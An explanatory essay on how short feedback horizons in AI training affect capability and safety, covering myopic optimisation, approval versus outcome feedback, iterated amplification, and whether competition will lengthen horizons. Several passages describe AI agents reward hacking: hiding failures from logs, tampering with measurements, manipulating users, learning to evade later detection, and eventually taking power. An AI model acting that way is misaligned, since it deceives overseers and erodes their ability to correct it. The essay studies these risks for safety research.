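# Short feedback horizons in AI training: what they cost in capability and whether competition lets them last

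## What a feedback horizon is and why it might be limited

The feedback horizon of a training process is the length of time, or the number of steps, over which later results can change the reward for an earlier action. Anyone who trains an AI agent sets a horizon, deliberately or by default. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions instead of answering one question, and is now usually a large language model with tools. Short horizons make training cheaper, and some safety researchers would keep them short on purpose, but an agent trained this way may be worse at work whose value only becomes clear later.

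An agent that maintains a company's software might fix bugs, add features and update the libraries the product depends on. The company could score each change by whether the test suite passes that afternoon, by the number of outages over the next month, or by what the software costs to maintain over the next two years. The two-year cost is much closer to what the company cares about, but waiting that long for a score is impractical.

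These measures can disagree. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-CI* that a brittle, hard-coded fix and clean, extensible code may pass the same tests, and that the difference appears only when someone has to build on the code. Their benchmark has 100 tasks from real Python projects, each covering on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes) of history. An agent works on each task for up to 20 rounds, building on its own earlier changes. When they gave the later rounds more weight, models from some developers dropped in the ranking and models from others climbed. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking something that had worked before.

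The company could have seen quite a lot of that damage on the day, judging by *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In that study, agents attempted the same later task twice, once on top of the human developers' code and once on top of the agent's own earlier changes. The share of tasks solved was 5.6 percentage points lower on the agents' own code, and 14.0 points lower when all the earlier tests had to pass as well. But two-thirds of the repositories that agents inherited from themselves were already failing earlier tests. Where the inherited code passed every test, and the next task was not already done, the disadvantage disappeared. The sequences were only three changes long, so the results are weak evidence about maintenance over two years. They do suggest that how well today's score predicts later maintenance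 problems depends partly on how good today's tests are.

### The two objectives

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The agent observes its situation and picks an action according to its policy, which for a language model is the model itself with its adjustable weights. The agent then receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions with high reward more likely, which is all that "reinforcing" an action means.

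The developer decides how much of the later reward counts toward an action. In the ordinary setup, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lays out, training looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿrₜ₊ₙ

Here t is the current step, rₜ is the reward at that step, and n is the number of steps left before the episode ends. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward a little more for every step it lies in the future. "Expected" means averaged over chance, both in the environment and in the agent's own choices. Myopic training, in its purest form, sets γ to 0. Everything after the first term drops out, and training maximises the expected value of

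rₜ

alone.

With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 15 steps from now counts as 0.86. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a rule of thumb that the effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or roughly 100 here. How long that is depends on the length of a step. If the maintenance agent takes one step a day, an outage a month away still counts for about three-quarters of its size, and one two years away counts for less than a thousandth. If a step is a single command that takes a minute, 100 steps take less than two hours.

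Discounting shrinks later rewards but never fully removes them, so it is poorly suited to guaranteeing that they have no influence. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on combining myopic training with an overseer's forward-looking judgment, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a strict cutoff that counts only the rewards of the next M steps. When M is more than one, rewards beyond the cutoff still have an indirect effect, because they shape how the agent behaves at later steps, and that behaviour affects what an earlier action earns within its own window. The researchers expect this effect to be milder than ordinary optimisation, though hard to predict.

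A model's feedback horizon cannot extend past the end of its training. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of a training run that starts in January and ends in July, so nothing that happens in August can have changed the model's weights. It also warns that what a developer calls an "episode" may not be the span that training actually rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with an agent that could either take a gain now or give it up to benefit its future self. The discount factor γ was set to 0, so that only immediate reward should count, and plain learning algorithms took the immediate gain as intended. But when an outer loop trained several learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, the agents often gave up the immediate gain. Q-learning, a standard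 algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, sometimes did so too.

A software company could do the same thing by accident if it trained twenty copies of the maintenance agent on same-day tests and, every quarter, kept the copies whose products had the fewest outages. It would be selecting agents on a quarter's results, even though their nominal feedback horizon is a day.

### Task length, horizon and the source of the reward

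People use "long-horizon" to describe both work that takes a long time and training that passes reward back over a long time. Task length is how long the work would take a skilled person. An agent can do long tasks without training on long-run outcomes, since it may have learned the method from human-written text or from practice on shorter tasks. A ten-minute fix can also have a two-year feedback horizon, if the company waits two years and bases the reward on the result.

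The number of steps in a training episode is also separate from how long the task would take a person. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of training methods for language-model agents, contrasts older preference training, where the model gives one response and the episode ends, with agent training, where rewards accumulate over many steps. In preference training, the response could be a whole program that would take a person a day to write, and the algorithm would still treat it as a single step.

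Feedback also differs in where the reward comes from. Outcome feedback is based on what happened after the agent acted, while approval feedback is based on an overseer's judgment, made before the results are known, of how good the action is for the future. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from a nonprofit research lab, illustrates the difference with an AI business adviser. Training the adviser on returns favours decisions that look good in hindsight, whereas training it on a supervisor's careful assessment favours decisions that look good in advance.

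For the maintenance agent, the combinations look like this:

| Training arrangement | Task length | Feedback horizon | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix; today's tests give the score | An hour | Same day | Outcome |
| Bug fix; next month's outages give the score | An hour | A month | Outcome |
| Database migration; an engineer scores each change in advance, and the score counts for that change only | A month | One change | Approval |
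| Database migration; the engineer gives the same scores, but they also count toward all earlier changes | A month | A month | Approval |

The two migrations differ only in how the engineer's scores are credited to the agent's steps, but that difference matters a great deal. Feedback on individual steps, which researchers call process supervision, often still rewards an agent for effects beyond the current step. If the training algorithm adds up the engineer's scores and credits the total to all the steps that came before, the agent can still be rewarded for an early change that only makes later changes easier to get approved.

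Approval can also turn back into outcome feedback, as when the engineer waits a month and checks the outage log before approving the changes. Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways of producing approval by how much outcomes influence it. Among the safest is for the overseer to judge whether a step would help if she had to finish the job herself. A looser and usually more practical way is for her to predict how useful the step will be, given that the agent will carry on. Using a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, is riskier because traders may foresee that a trick will succeed and bid it up without anyone mentioning that it is a trick. At the other extreme, the overseer carries out the whole course of action in the real world and scores the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

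### The safety reason for a limit

Suppose the company scores its agent on the month's outages, as logged by the monitoring system. In the first week, the agent reorganises the alerting code. The change looks like tidying, but it also stops one type of failure from reaching the log. The log is clean for the next three weeks, and the reward is high. With a feedback horizon of a month, training credits some of that reward to the first-week change and makes similar changes more likely. This can happen even if nobody at the company notices and the agent didn't intend to hide failures the first time.

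Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. It is multi-step when it requires at least two actions, as with the alerting change and the quiet weeks that follow.

If the horizon is instead one change, and an engineer scores each change before it ships, the alerting rewrite earns only the score she gives it. The clean log arrives weeks later, too late to affect that score. Even if she misses the trick, the model gains nothing from it unless it makes her score the change higher, and an odd, unrequested rewrite of the alerting code will probably score below ordinary work. Farquhar and colleagues prove a formal version of this. At each step, an agent under their scheme has an incentive to influence the current state and reward, including approval, but not later states or rewards.

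The usual alternative is to catch reward hacking and penalise it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the training of two language models, describes regular audits of the agents' work and a grader that cuts the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. The logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout. This is useful, but the figure includes only hacks that the checks recognised, and the argument for limiting the horizon concerns hacks that nobody recognises.

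An overseer can also miss more in a long sequence of actions. In an interview with Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of MONA's designers, argued that an agent has many more ways to trick an evaluator in ten steps than in one. Over ten steps, the agent can also drift, through moves that look only slightly strange, into situations that people do not understand at all, where the overseer has little to go on except the reward number.

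### What a limit leaves open

A short horizon doesn't prevent a hack that fits inside one step. The maintenance agent could write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer, which would pass today's tests and earn today's reward. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened in the MONA experiments, where a penalty on long code limited it. He defends the method by arguing that such tricks are easier to detect and fix in a single step than across several. That seems right, but only if the steps are small. If the agent works alone for a week and hands in the result as one "step", the whole alerting scheme fits inside it.

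The limit also doesn't guarantee that the model thinks only about the short term. In Carlsmith's example, training on a ten-minute window could produce a model that wants gold coins within ten minutes or one that wants gold coins over all time. Both may collect the same coins during training, and the algorithm has no direct way to prefer the first. According to *Open Problems with Myopia*, even an agent with short-term motives might act deceptively if it cannot tell whether it is in training or in use and expects to gain more than it loses. A horizon limit removes one source of pressure toward long schemes, but it doesn't remove tendencies the model acquired from earlier training or through generalisation. The loose link between the training window and what the model learns also gives short-horizon agents a chance of being useful on long tasks, so there is a reason to keep it.

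A harder objection is that an overseer who judges a step by imagining the future can be fooled by what she imagines. Filan suggested to Lindner that the danger lies with an overseer who foresees only part of the hack. If she foresees none of it, she gives no credit for setting it up, and if she foresees all of it, she objects. But if she sees that the outages will vanish and not why, she approves. Lindner agreed that this could happen, particularly with something like a prediction market, but thought it unlikely. His judgment may hold for a person reading code changes, but it is less reassuring for a company that keeps buying better forecasts to make its approval scores more useful, since better forecasts of results move an overseer from foreseeing nothing toward foreseeing only part of the hack.

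The company will also want better forecasts, because an engineer who scores changes in advance has to guess what they will cost in two years, while outcome training would use the actual costs. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than ordinary training, and they do not recommend it for current systems. Ought expected that there would eventually be strong pressure to tune the parts of most digital systems to overall results. The company gives up little by keeping the horizon short if the engineer's guesses are good, but if they are poor, a competitor that trains on real outages and costs may end up with the better agent. The case for a limit therefore depends on how much it reduces performance, who has reason to drop it once others do, and whether better judgment or a different way of dividing the work can make up the loss.

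## The case that competition will lengthen feedback horizons

People who expect competition to lengthen feedback horizons point first to plans that work for reasons nobody could have given beforehand. Suppose the maintenance agent proposes splitting one trouble-free part of the product into four. The engineer sees extra work and no benefit, so she scores the change low. If the company had shipped it, new features would have cost half as much two years later, because customers' requests tend to divide the same way. The agent learned that pattern from thousands of other products, and no engineer has ever described it. Approval feedback teaches the agent to stop making such proposals, whereas a reward based on the two-year cost would teach it to make more of them.

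MONA gives no reward for plans that people don't understand, since those may be reward hacks, as Lindner told Filan in the AXRP (2025) interview. Some of those plans may instead be excellent, but an overseer who can't understand them can't reward the excellent ones without also rewarding the hacks. Any method that relies on an overseer's foresight has this weakness, and MONA accepts it deliberately.

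How much capability is lost to short feedback horizons depends on how often a good plan lacks an explanation short enough for a person to check. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, gives the example of a queen sacrifice in chess. The sacrifice may be the best move only because there is an answer to every reply the opponent could make, and to every reply after that, so the full explanation is a tree of moves too large for anyone to read. A firm that took its strategy from an AI like this would have to follow it blindly, and would see the benefit only by sticking with it for the long term. Barak and Edelman describe such an AI in order to argue against it, and they see little evidence that strategies like this work in running a company. They do work in games, where the usual example is AlphaGo's Move 37, which professional commentators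 at first took for a mistake.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two prominent reinforcement-learning researchers, expect the same thing far beyond games. They write that most language models learn from "human prejudgement", which amounts to approval feedback. They think this usually puts a hard ceiling on performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. An AI trained 1,000 years ago on the best human reasoning might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. People got past each view by running experiments. Silver and Sutton would therefore take rewards from the world itself, such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam results. They would still use human opinion if it comes after the result, since someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe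 better than an expert who has only read it.

They also want agents to learn from "streams" of experience that run for months or years, instead of short episodes that each start afresh. A health agent could follow someone's sleep and diet over many months, and a science agent could work toward a new material. Some steps would bring no immediate benefit, or even do harm in the short run, but still contribute to success later.

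The argument for real-world rewards doesn't establish the need for long streams of experience. A real-world reward can arrive within minutes, as when someone eats a cake and reports how it was. Silver and Sutton's main recent example, the mathematics system AlphaProof, started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, which can check a proof without waiting on the outside world. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning's earlier successes came in simulators with clear rewards, and that those agents never moved on to open-ended real problems. They give reasons for training over months or years and imagine uses for it, but offer no measurements. A company could accept everything they say about prejudgement and still base all its rewards on same-day results, so some other pressure would have to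 make it use results that take a year to arrive.

### How repairs lengthen the horizon

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked on training language models from human feedback, described one such push toward longer horizons in a 2022 comment on Barak and Edelman's essay. The essay treats long-horizon AI as something people would build for its superior planning. In Christiano's scenario, companies that only want good code end up with long horizons as they fix faults.

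Christiano imagines an AI that writes software for a business. It has learned a great deal about code, servers and user behavior from quick feedback, but it understands the overall business no better than a person does, and perhaps worse. Its owner can train it with process feedback, which means reading the code, asking the AI to explain its decisions and judging everything on paper. Or she can use outcome feedback, which means running the code, measuring how much computing it uses and seeing what users say in the first hour. Christiano thinks that running an engineer's code is an extremely helpful way to evaluate it, and that it helps more as the engineer gets better and the owner becomes less able to judge the decisions herself. So even an AI with no special skill at long-range planning loses some capability under process feedback, though he doesn't claim to know how much.

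If the owner trains on outcomes, her feedback horizon is still only an hour. But training then favours any code that makes the first hour look good, including code that tampers with logs, destroys user reports or manipulates users. She can try to secure every measurement, so that code can score well only by producing good results. Christiano sees this as the start of a lasting conflict between people and the systems they delegate work to. Using other AI systems as inspectors may not end the conflict, because they could tamper with their own measurements too.

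The owner discovers some of the tampering later, when she talks to users outside the normal channels, notices that visitors aren't coming back, or finds that the resource figures were fake. Suppose that after a month she has thirty confirmed cases. If she ignores them, she keeps paying for a model that she knows hides faults. If she gives up outcome feedback, she makes the model worse at all its work to fix misconduct in a small part of it. Or she can label the thirty cases as bad behaviour and train on them, which takes little work and will probably stop her seeing the problem. Almost any manager would choose the last option. Her feedback horizon has then gone from an hour to a month, because something she learned after a month has changed the reward for an action.

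Christiano points out that this training could teach the model not to tamper with measurements, or only not to tamper in ways the owner would later catch. The second lesson gives the model a long-term goal, avoiding discovery over the next month, when the owner only wanted a short-term job done. Tampering that takes more than a month to discover survives the training. When an annual audit finds some of it, the owner trains on that too, and the horizon becomes a year. Because each repair is as sensible as the first, this can happen without anyone deciding to train on yearly outcomes.

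Christiano writes that if people keep training away every failure they can correct, they will eventually be left with total failures that they can't correct, for example because AI systems have permanently taken power from them. He compares this to overfitting, where a model matches its training data so closely that it misses the general pattern. The model's owner wanted it to do nothing bad, but she trained it on whether she eventually noticed something bad. This can happen even if the model isn't brilliant at long-range work, because it can use its short-term skills to stop people from detecting its mistakes.

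The same drift can happen without any training on the incidents. Suppose 95% of a company's AI systems have short-term goals and 5% have long-term ones. The 95% may keep tampering whenever they have the chance, and keep getting caught. If the company retires the systems it catches, it ends up with the other 5%. The experiment by Krueger and colleagues, in which copies of the best learners replaced the worst, was a simplified version of this process.

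Under a strict horizon limit, a company could not train directly on its own incident reports. It could still use them to teach its engineers what to look for, so that they score the next suspicious change lower before its results come in. But that is slower than adding thirty examples to the training data, and it fails if the engineers still can't recognise the trick.

One commenter replied that Christiano's story requires businesses to ignore the danger he describes. A company with a dishonest AI is much like one with a dishonest employee or sloppy accounts, and companies spend money to avoid both because they bear the losses. Another commenter expected society to bear most of the harm, and compared the quick fix to the overuse of antibiotics, where each prescription solves somebody's immediate problem. Christiano answered that tampering would almost certainly hurt the company's profits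 somewhat, but that a little extra training can quickly remove any fault common enough to hurt profits, so self-interest would lead the company to make those repairs. He thought companies would probably adopt a proper technical solution if a fairly easy one existed. Without one, he expected the work to go to the organisations and teams most willing to take the shortcut, on the grounds that someone else would do it if they didn't.

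Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering with quick measurements would become a significant problem, soon enough to matter, if people kept building AI with roughly the techniques of the time. He could also accept a 75% chance that having many AI systems do small jobs and check each other's work would avoid trouble, but he objected to putting that chance at 99%.

### Companies that build for today's horizon

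Another commenter under the same essay considered companies that try to be careful. Suppose AI systems at any given time can pursue goals over a horizon of at most h, and a company worried about long-term goals resolves to build systems for horizon h and no longer. A company interested only in profit or prestige would do the same, the commenter wrote, because h is the longest horizon the technology allows. If h is an hour this year, a day next year and a month the year after, the careful company goes from an hour to a month along with everyone else without breaking its rule.

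The commenter thought it would be more useful for researchers to choose a long-horizon task and try to solve it with systems optimised only over a shorter horizon. For the maintenance agent, that would mean keeping the two-year cost as the goal while training on nothing later than the same day's tests. Any success would give developers less reason to lengthen the training horizon for longer tasks.

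In a separate exchange about whether AI systems will learn to pursue whatever people can measure, Christiano gave a reason to expect feedback horizons to lengthen. Trying to make money over 100 minutes, he wrote, is very different from trying to make it over a year, and is almost completely useless outside a few areas such as day trading. He argued that useful work involves preparing for the future and gaining influence that can serve many purposes, so developers will look for any method that gives good behaviour over long periods. He added that a horizon long enough to be useful would also be long enough to resemble even longer ones.

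Competition could favour longer horizons even if their advantage isn't large. The commenter who wrote about horizon h imagined that optimising for the long term might be worth no more than a 50% increase in computing power, and thought this could be enough for almost everyone to adopt it, unless researchers, regulators and the public broadly agreed that long-horizon systems were more dangerous. One of the essay's two authors replied that the outcome depends on how performance grows with the horizon. Longer horizons make the training signal weaker and the data scarcer. If the gains shrink while these problems grow, the most efficient horizon could stay short for a long time, far below what an AI would need to plan a takeover.

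Carlsmith notes that a company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit doesn't have time to train it on many year-long episodes. He expects developers to look for ways around this, such as rewarding the model's short-term behaviour according to how well they think it will serve the long-term result. The feedback horizon would stay short, but the developers would be trying to train a model that aims at next year's profit. He worries that such judgments are harder to interpret than real results. A manager might be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but have no idea whether it will also do a lot of harm to others. Competition could therefore produce models with long-term aims while barely lengthening the feedback horizon, and a rule based only on the horizon would not cover them.

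### Why end-to-end training is hard to reverse

Ought reached a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI misbehaves. It calls outcome-based optimisation an "attractor", a state that systems tend to move toward and then stay in. In one of its examples, the designers of a system that answers questions from the web could train one network to write search queries, another to pick out the relevant passages and a third to summarise them, using human feedback on each job. They could then tune the query writer for whatever leads to highly rated final answers, as OpenAI did with WebGPT. According to Ought, a developer can almost always improve a system on any one measure by optimising the whole system for that measure.

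Components trained together on final outcomes lose their separate meanings. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has a component that looks like a model of the game. But its designers trained all the components together to predict and win rewards, so that component need not contain anything a person would recognise as the state of the board. If the query writer is trained this way, nobody can score a query on its own, since one that looks like nonsense may be exactly what the next component needs. This makes it hard to return to judging each step separately. The forum version of Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* states in its opening summary that lock-in applies much more to outcome-based systems than to process-based ones.

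This kind of training lengthens the feedback horizon as measured in steps, though the whole chain may take only a few seconds. It supports the larger prediction mainly as a precedent. Computer vision and language processing both started with structured systems, but end-to-end systems later replaced them and did much better on the standard benchmarks. Ought also saw a cultural cause. In 2022 it judged that DeepMind and OpenAI had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and that their researchers preferred training on outcomes even where it worked worse. The commenter on horizon h noticed the same preference among deep-learning researchers generally.

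Ought hoped that process-based systems might stay process-based by checking their own changes. In an advanced system of this kind, one component proposes each change and gives reasons for it, and another looks for errors before the change takes effect. Someday the first component will propose adjusting some weights simply because doing so improves the overall results. The checker will weigh the pros and cons and reject the change, because it would break the rule that every component must have a clear role that makes sense apart from the overall goal. Ought admitted that this protection is much narrower than the pressure to optimize for overall results. It works only within a single system, and it requires a fairly sharp distinction between components that have a clear role and those that don't.

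Ivan Vendrov, replying on the forum, asked why the maintainers of such a system would include that rule. He agreed that it would work, but said that in any real deployment they would face strong pressure to optimise everything for the outcome. I think this is the right objection, because the checker can refuse a component's proposal but can't stop the maintainers from deleting the rule.

He thought process-based systems had a better chance of winning on price. To build a robotic arm, a company could train one network to turn camera images directly into motor commands, or it could connect a general-purpose vision network to a general-purpose movement network through a shared description of objects. The second is likely to be much cheaper, because many other products can share the cost of training both networks. That gives companies a commercial reason to keep the parts separate, at least while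 training costs more than running the system.

### From tools to agents

Some people proposed a different restriction to make AI safe, which was to build only "tools" that answer questions and leave all the acting to humans. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argues in an older essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents will beat tools on both economics and intelligence.

The economic argument is largely about speed. If human checks account for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make those decisions more than twice as fast, and a rival gains more from removing the human as the programs get better. Human-computer chess teams went through something similar. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders, but by about 2007 the humans' own mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games.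 The argument applies only partly to feedback horizons, because under MONA the overseer judges steps during training and the finished agent can work without waiting for her. Slow approval therefore makes the agent more expensive to train but not slower to use.

Gwern's argument about intelligence includes a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, because it can act where acting helps and otherwise just answer questions. The same reasoning applies to a developer who is free to use late outcomes, since she can give them no weight where they don't help. But this reasoning is about the best agent that unlimited training could find. Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a horizon long enough to benefit from exploration. A developer who trains on a few noisy results that arrive two years late may well get a worse agent than if she had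 relied on an engineer's guesses.

He accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters, or worry about many systems failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to remain.

### What the case depends on

The prediction that competition will lengthen feedback horizons needs most of the following claims to be true.

1. Overseers undervalue a good share of the best plans in work that companies pay for. If an engineer's forecasts are nearly as good a guide as the real two-year cost, Silver and Sutton's ceiling is too high to matter commercially.

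2. Practice on short tasks doesn't carry over well enough to long ones. Christiano himself observed that models trained only to predict the next word have a reasonable understanding of how the world changes over long periods, and he expected this to improve without any longer horizon. If it improves far enough, companies can have long-range competence without paying for long-range feedback.

3. Agents tamper with quick measurements often enough to cost money, and later measurement is a cheaper remedy than better tests or tighter security.

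4. Training on incidents that surface late teaches concealment at least some of the time. Christiano left open which of the two lessons a model would learn. If it is nearly always the honest one, the repairs stop after a round or two, with the horizon only slightly longer than before.

5. Companies can get enough late results to train on. Christiano thought that 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans was a realistic number, and that going from a month to two years would be a small step for methods that had already gone from a second to a month. Even so, he put the chance that usefully long outcomes would be far too expensive for training at close to even. His opponent in that exchange replied that people themselves learn very little from year-long trial and error, because it is so slow. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about new drugs, whose trials can't finish overnight, and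 suggest that such delays may act as a natural brake on AI's self-improvement.

6. A company that lengthens its horizon profits before the harm reaches it, or the harm falls mostly on other people. If concealed faults come back quickly and expensively to the company that trained them in, its competitors have a reason to keep their own horizons short.

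## The case that decomposition and foresight keep short-horizon agents competitive

Much of the work that people would most like help with produces too few late results to train on. Ought lists government policy, planning by people and institutions, research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), and forecasting over years or decades, such as the long-term consequences of vaccines. It considers outcome data for these tasks "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather. A government that adopts a new law gets one result, years later, mixed up with the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime, and no developer can train an agent on ten thousand such results. All developers have to rely on somebody's judgment for these tasks, so one who keeps the feedback horizon short gives up very little.

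People already trust much work without having seen how similar work turned out. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, though nobody had launched a telescope like it before. Archaeologists who date the first stone tools can never check their answer. They infer it from the age of the sediment, which they estimate from minerals that record the earth's past magnetic polarity.

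Ought also thinks that fast feedback makes AI good at the wrong things. Data on what keeps people watching videos, or what persuades them in short conversations, is much easier to gather than data on what a policy does over 30 years. If that is right, a company that learns to train AI on judgment can offer help that competitors who train on outcomes can't, which gives it a commercial reason to keep training that way.

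The argument is weaker for a business, which eventually sees its results. Ought describes training a business adviser on returns, on the advance judgment of a supervisor with AI tools, or through a compromise. In the compromise, the adviser starts from decisions that people would choose in advance, and when several look about equally good, a black-box predictor of long-term results picks between them. The predictor can learn from old product launches, but the sales from a new one never change the reward for the decisions behind it, so the feedback horizon stays short. The predictor may still favour a trick that nobody noticed, which is also a risk with prediction markets.

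Even within one business, data is much scarcer for some decisions than for others. A trading desk gets thousands of results a day, while a company that launches one product a year might wait a decade for ten. Real outcomes are therefore a much stronger alternative to the supervisor's judgment when the adviser works on trades than when it works on launches.

### Recognising a plan you couldn't have invented

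If everyone has to rely on judgment, the agent might seem unable to do better than its judge. Christiano considered this problem in a 2014 essay, *Approval directed agents*, which imagines an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano accepted that whichever of them is weaker limits the result, since Arthur acts only on what looks good to both. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist.

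He still expected Hugh to achieve much more with Arthur than alone. Arthur only predicts Hugh's ratings, so it can predict how Hugh would rate a decision if he had far more time than he really does, along with powerful computers and a staff of assistants. Hugh could also rate smaller steps, such as a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, rather than just its final move. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second, each as good as Hugh could make after long thought, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh. Arthur can also advise Hugh on his ratings, and later oversee a more powerful successor.

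How Hugh expresses his approval matters too. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under him, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead rates crossing an unsafe bridge at −1,000, the expected rating of crossing falls to about −9, and Arthur turns back. An overseer who only picks her favourite plan would therefore train an agent to accept small chances of disaster. To avoid this, she also has to rate how bad the failures would be, which is harder than picking a favourite.

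Christiano was "cautiously optimistic" that such an agent could be as useful as one that pursues goals directly, without an extremely powerful overseer. Lindner told Filan in 2025 that he often reads a student's research proposal and thinks someone should definitely do it, though he would never have come up with it himself. An agent trained on his approval could therefore become a much better researcher than he is, and better researchers could judge it in his place. Lindner thought this approach could go well beyond human level, far enough to automate alignment research, though he didn't claim it would match the best that outcome training could achieve with a well-specified reward and some luck.

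His example shows that he can recognise proposals he finds excellent, but not how often those projects succeed, which a competitor with real results would know. Judging a proposal is easier than inventing one, but it still involves predicting whether the project will succeed.

Go offers a clearer case because the results are not in doubt. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought that people had understood AlphaGo's Move 37 better than its reputation suggests. AlphaGo's opponent, Lee Sedol, thought hard about the move when he came back to the board, rather than dismissing it, and the commentators seemed to follow the idea once they saw it. Filan found some of the AI's opening moves harder to understand, because they look bad until you play out the next ten moves or so, in a game that typically lasts about 200. Lindner suggested that a team of experts could debate a strange move before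 rating it.

This partly answers Barak and Edelman's example of the queen sacrifice. A judge doesn't need the full tree of replies if a short look ahead, with help, shows that the move is promising. Filan proposed training a Go program on the approval of a program that plays like a strong amateur, to see how far it would surpass its judge.

### Dividing up a year's work

A better judge is less necessary if the work is split into pieces small enough for an ordinary judge to evaluate. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a project to find out whether people can solve hard problems by making small contributions without knowing the big picture. In 15 minutes with a computer, a person can look up facts, do calculations and weigh a few considerations, but probably can't learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. Factored cognition means splitting a large task into many pieces that each take about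 that long. Each piece has to make sense on its own so that someone can judge it without knowing how the whole task turned out. Deciding how to split a task is itself a task, so an AI can eventually do that too.

Suppose a company has a year to launch a new accounting product. It could start in one country in the spring, or everywhere in December. The product manager might divide the decision like this:

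- Which plan should we follow?
  - How much would each plan sell?
    - Which of our customers have asked for this, and where are they?
    - What do they pay for the software they use now?
  - What would each plan cost?
    - Which countries' tax rules must the product handle on the first day?
    - How many support staff did the last two launches need?
  - What could go wrong, and could we undo it?
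  - How do the answers above affect each other?

The last question, about how the parts interact, is easy to leave out. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) includes a similar question when it divides the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. In the product launch, a low price might raise sales but also attract the customers who need the most support. Someone who studied only sales or only costs would miss this.

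Iterated amplification is a way to train an agent on pieces like these without waiting for the launch. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe four processes that run side by side:

1. The manager takes a question, puts smaller questions to copies of the agent, and combines their answers into her own. At first the copies answer at random and she ignores them, so she can manage only small questions, such as how many support staff the last launch needed.
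2. A second model learns to imitate her, both in choosing the smaller questions and in combining the answers. This takes much less data than learning to do the whole job.
3. The imitator works with copies of the agent to answer many more questions than she has time for.
4. The agent trains on those questions and answers until it can answer them directly.

Once the agent can handle the small questions, the manager can use it to answer larger ones, such as what each plan would cost. The agent learns to answer those too, and after enough rounds it can compare the two launch plans on its own. If H is the manager and Xₙ is the agent after n rounds, then

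Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Xₙ))

"Amplify" means having the manager work with several copies of the agent, and "distill" means training a single model to reproduce their joint output faster. Ajeya Cotra uses these terms in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's idea. One commenter on the summary worked out the simplest case, in which the manager always uses two copies and the first agent is useless. After n rounds, the agent imitates a team of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is one person after the first round, three after the second and 1,023 after the tenth.

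The arithmetic assumes that nothing goes wrong in the copying and that a larger team produces better answers. Christiano and colleagues need the team to be only modestly better. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the agent can learn from the team's answers. The copies can also work one after another, without the office politics that slow down human teams. As a hypothetical example, the researchers applied the same approach to comparing two designs for a public transit system, where new data on long-term results would arrive with a ten-year delay. Their experiments used small algorithmic problems that a program split up, so the results don't show whether people can divide up messy work like a product launch.

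The finished agent may learn to treat the problem as a whole instead of dividing it up as the manager did, which is often much more efficient. Efficiency matters for competition because a company that had to run a thousand copies for every decision would lose on price. Cotra expects the finished agent to cost about as much to run as a conventionally trained one, but leaves open how much it would cost to train.

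After the manager chooses a plan, she still has to carry it out over the year. Suppose the agent proposes the next steps each week, and she scores them before anyone acts on them. She starts in one country, and in the fifth month sales there are poor. The agent can read the sales figures and suggest a lower price, and she can use the same figures to judge that suggestion. But the figures don't change the reward for the steps the agent proposed in the fourth month. An agent with a short feedback horizon can therefore respond to late results throughout the year, but it doesn't learn directly from them which of its earlier steps deserve credit or blame. The manager may work some of that out and score proposals for the next launch differently.

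A week may be the wrong interval. Lindner advised choosing the longest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. He would set the length partly by testing how well the overseers judge work over different periods. For the accounting product, a month might be fine for drafting advertisements, while an hour might be too long for changing customers' payment records.

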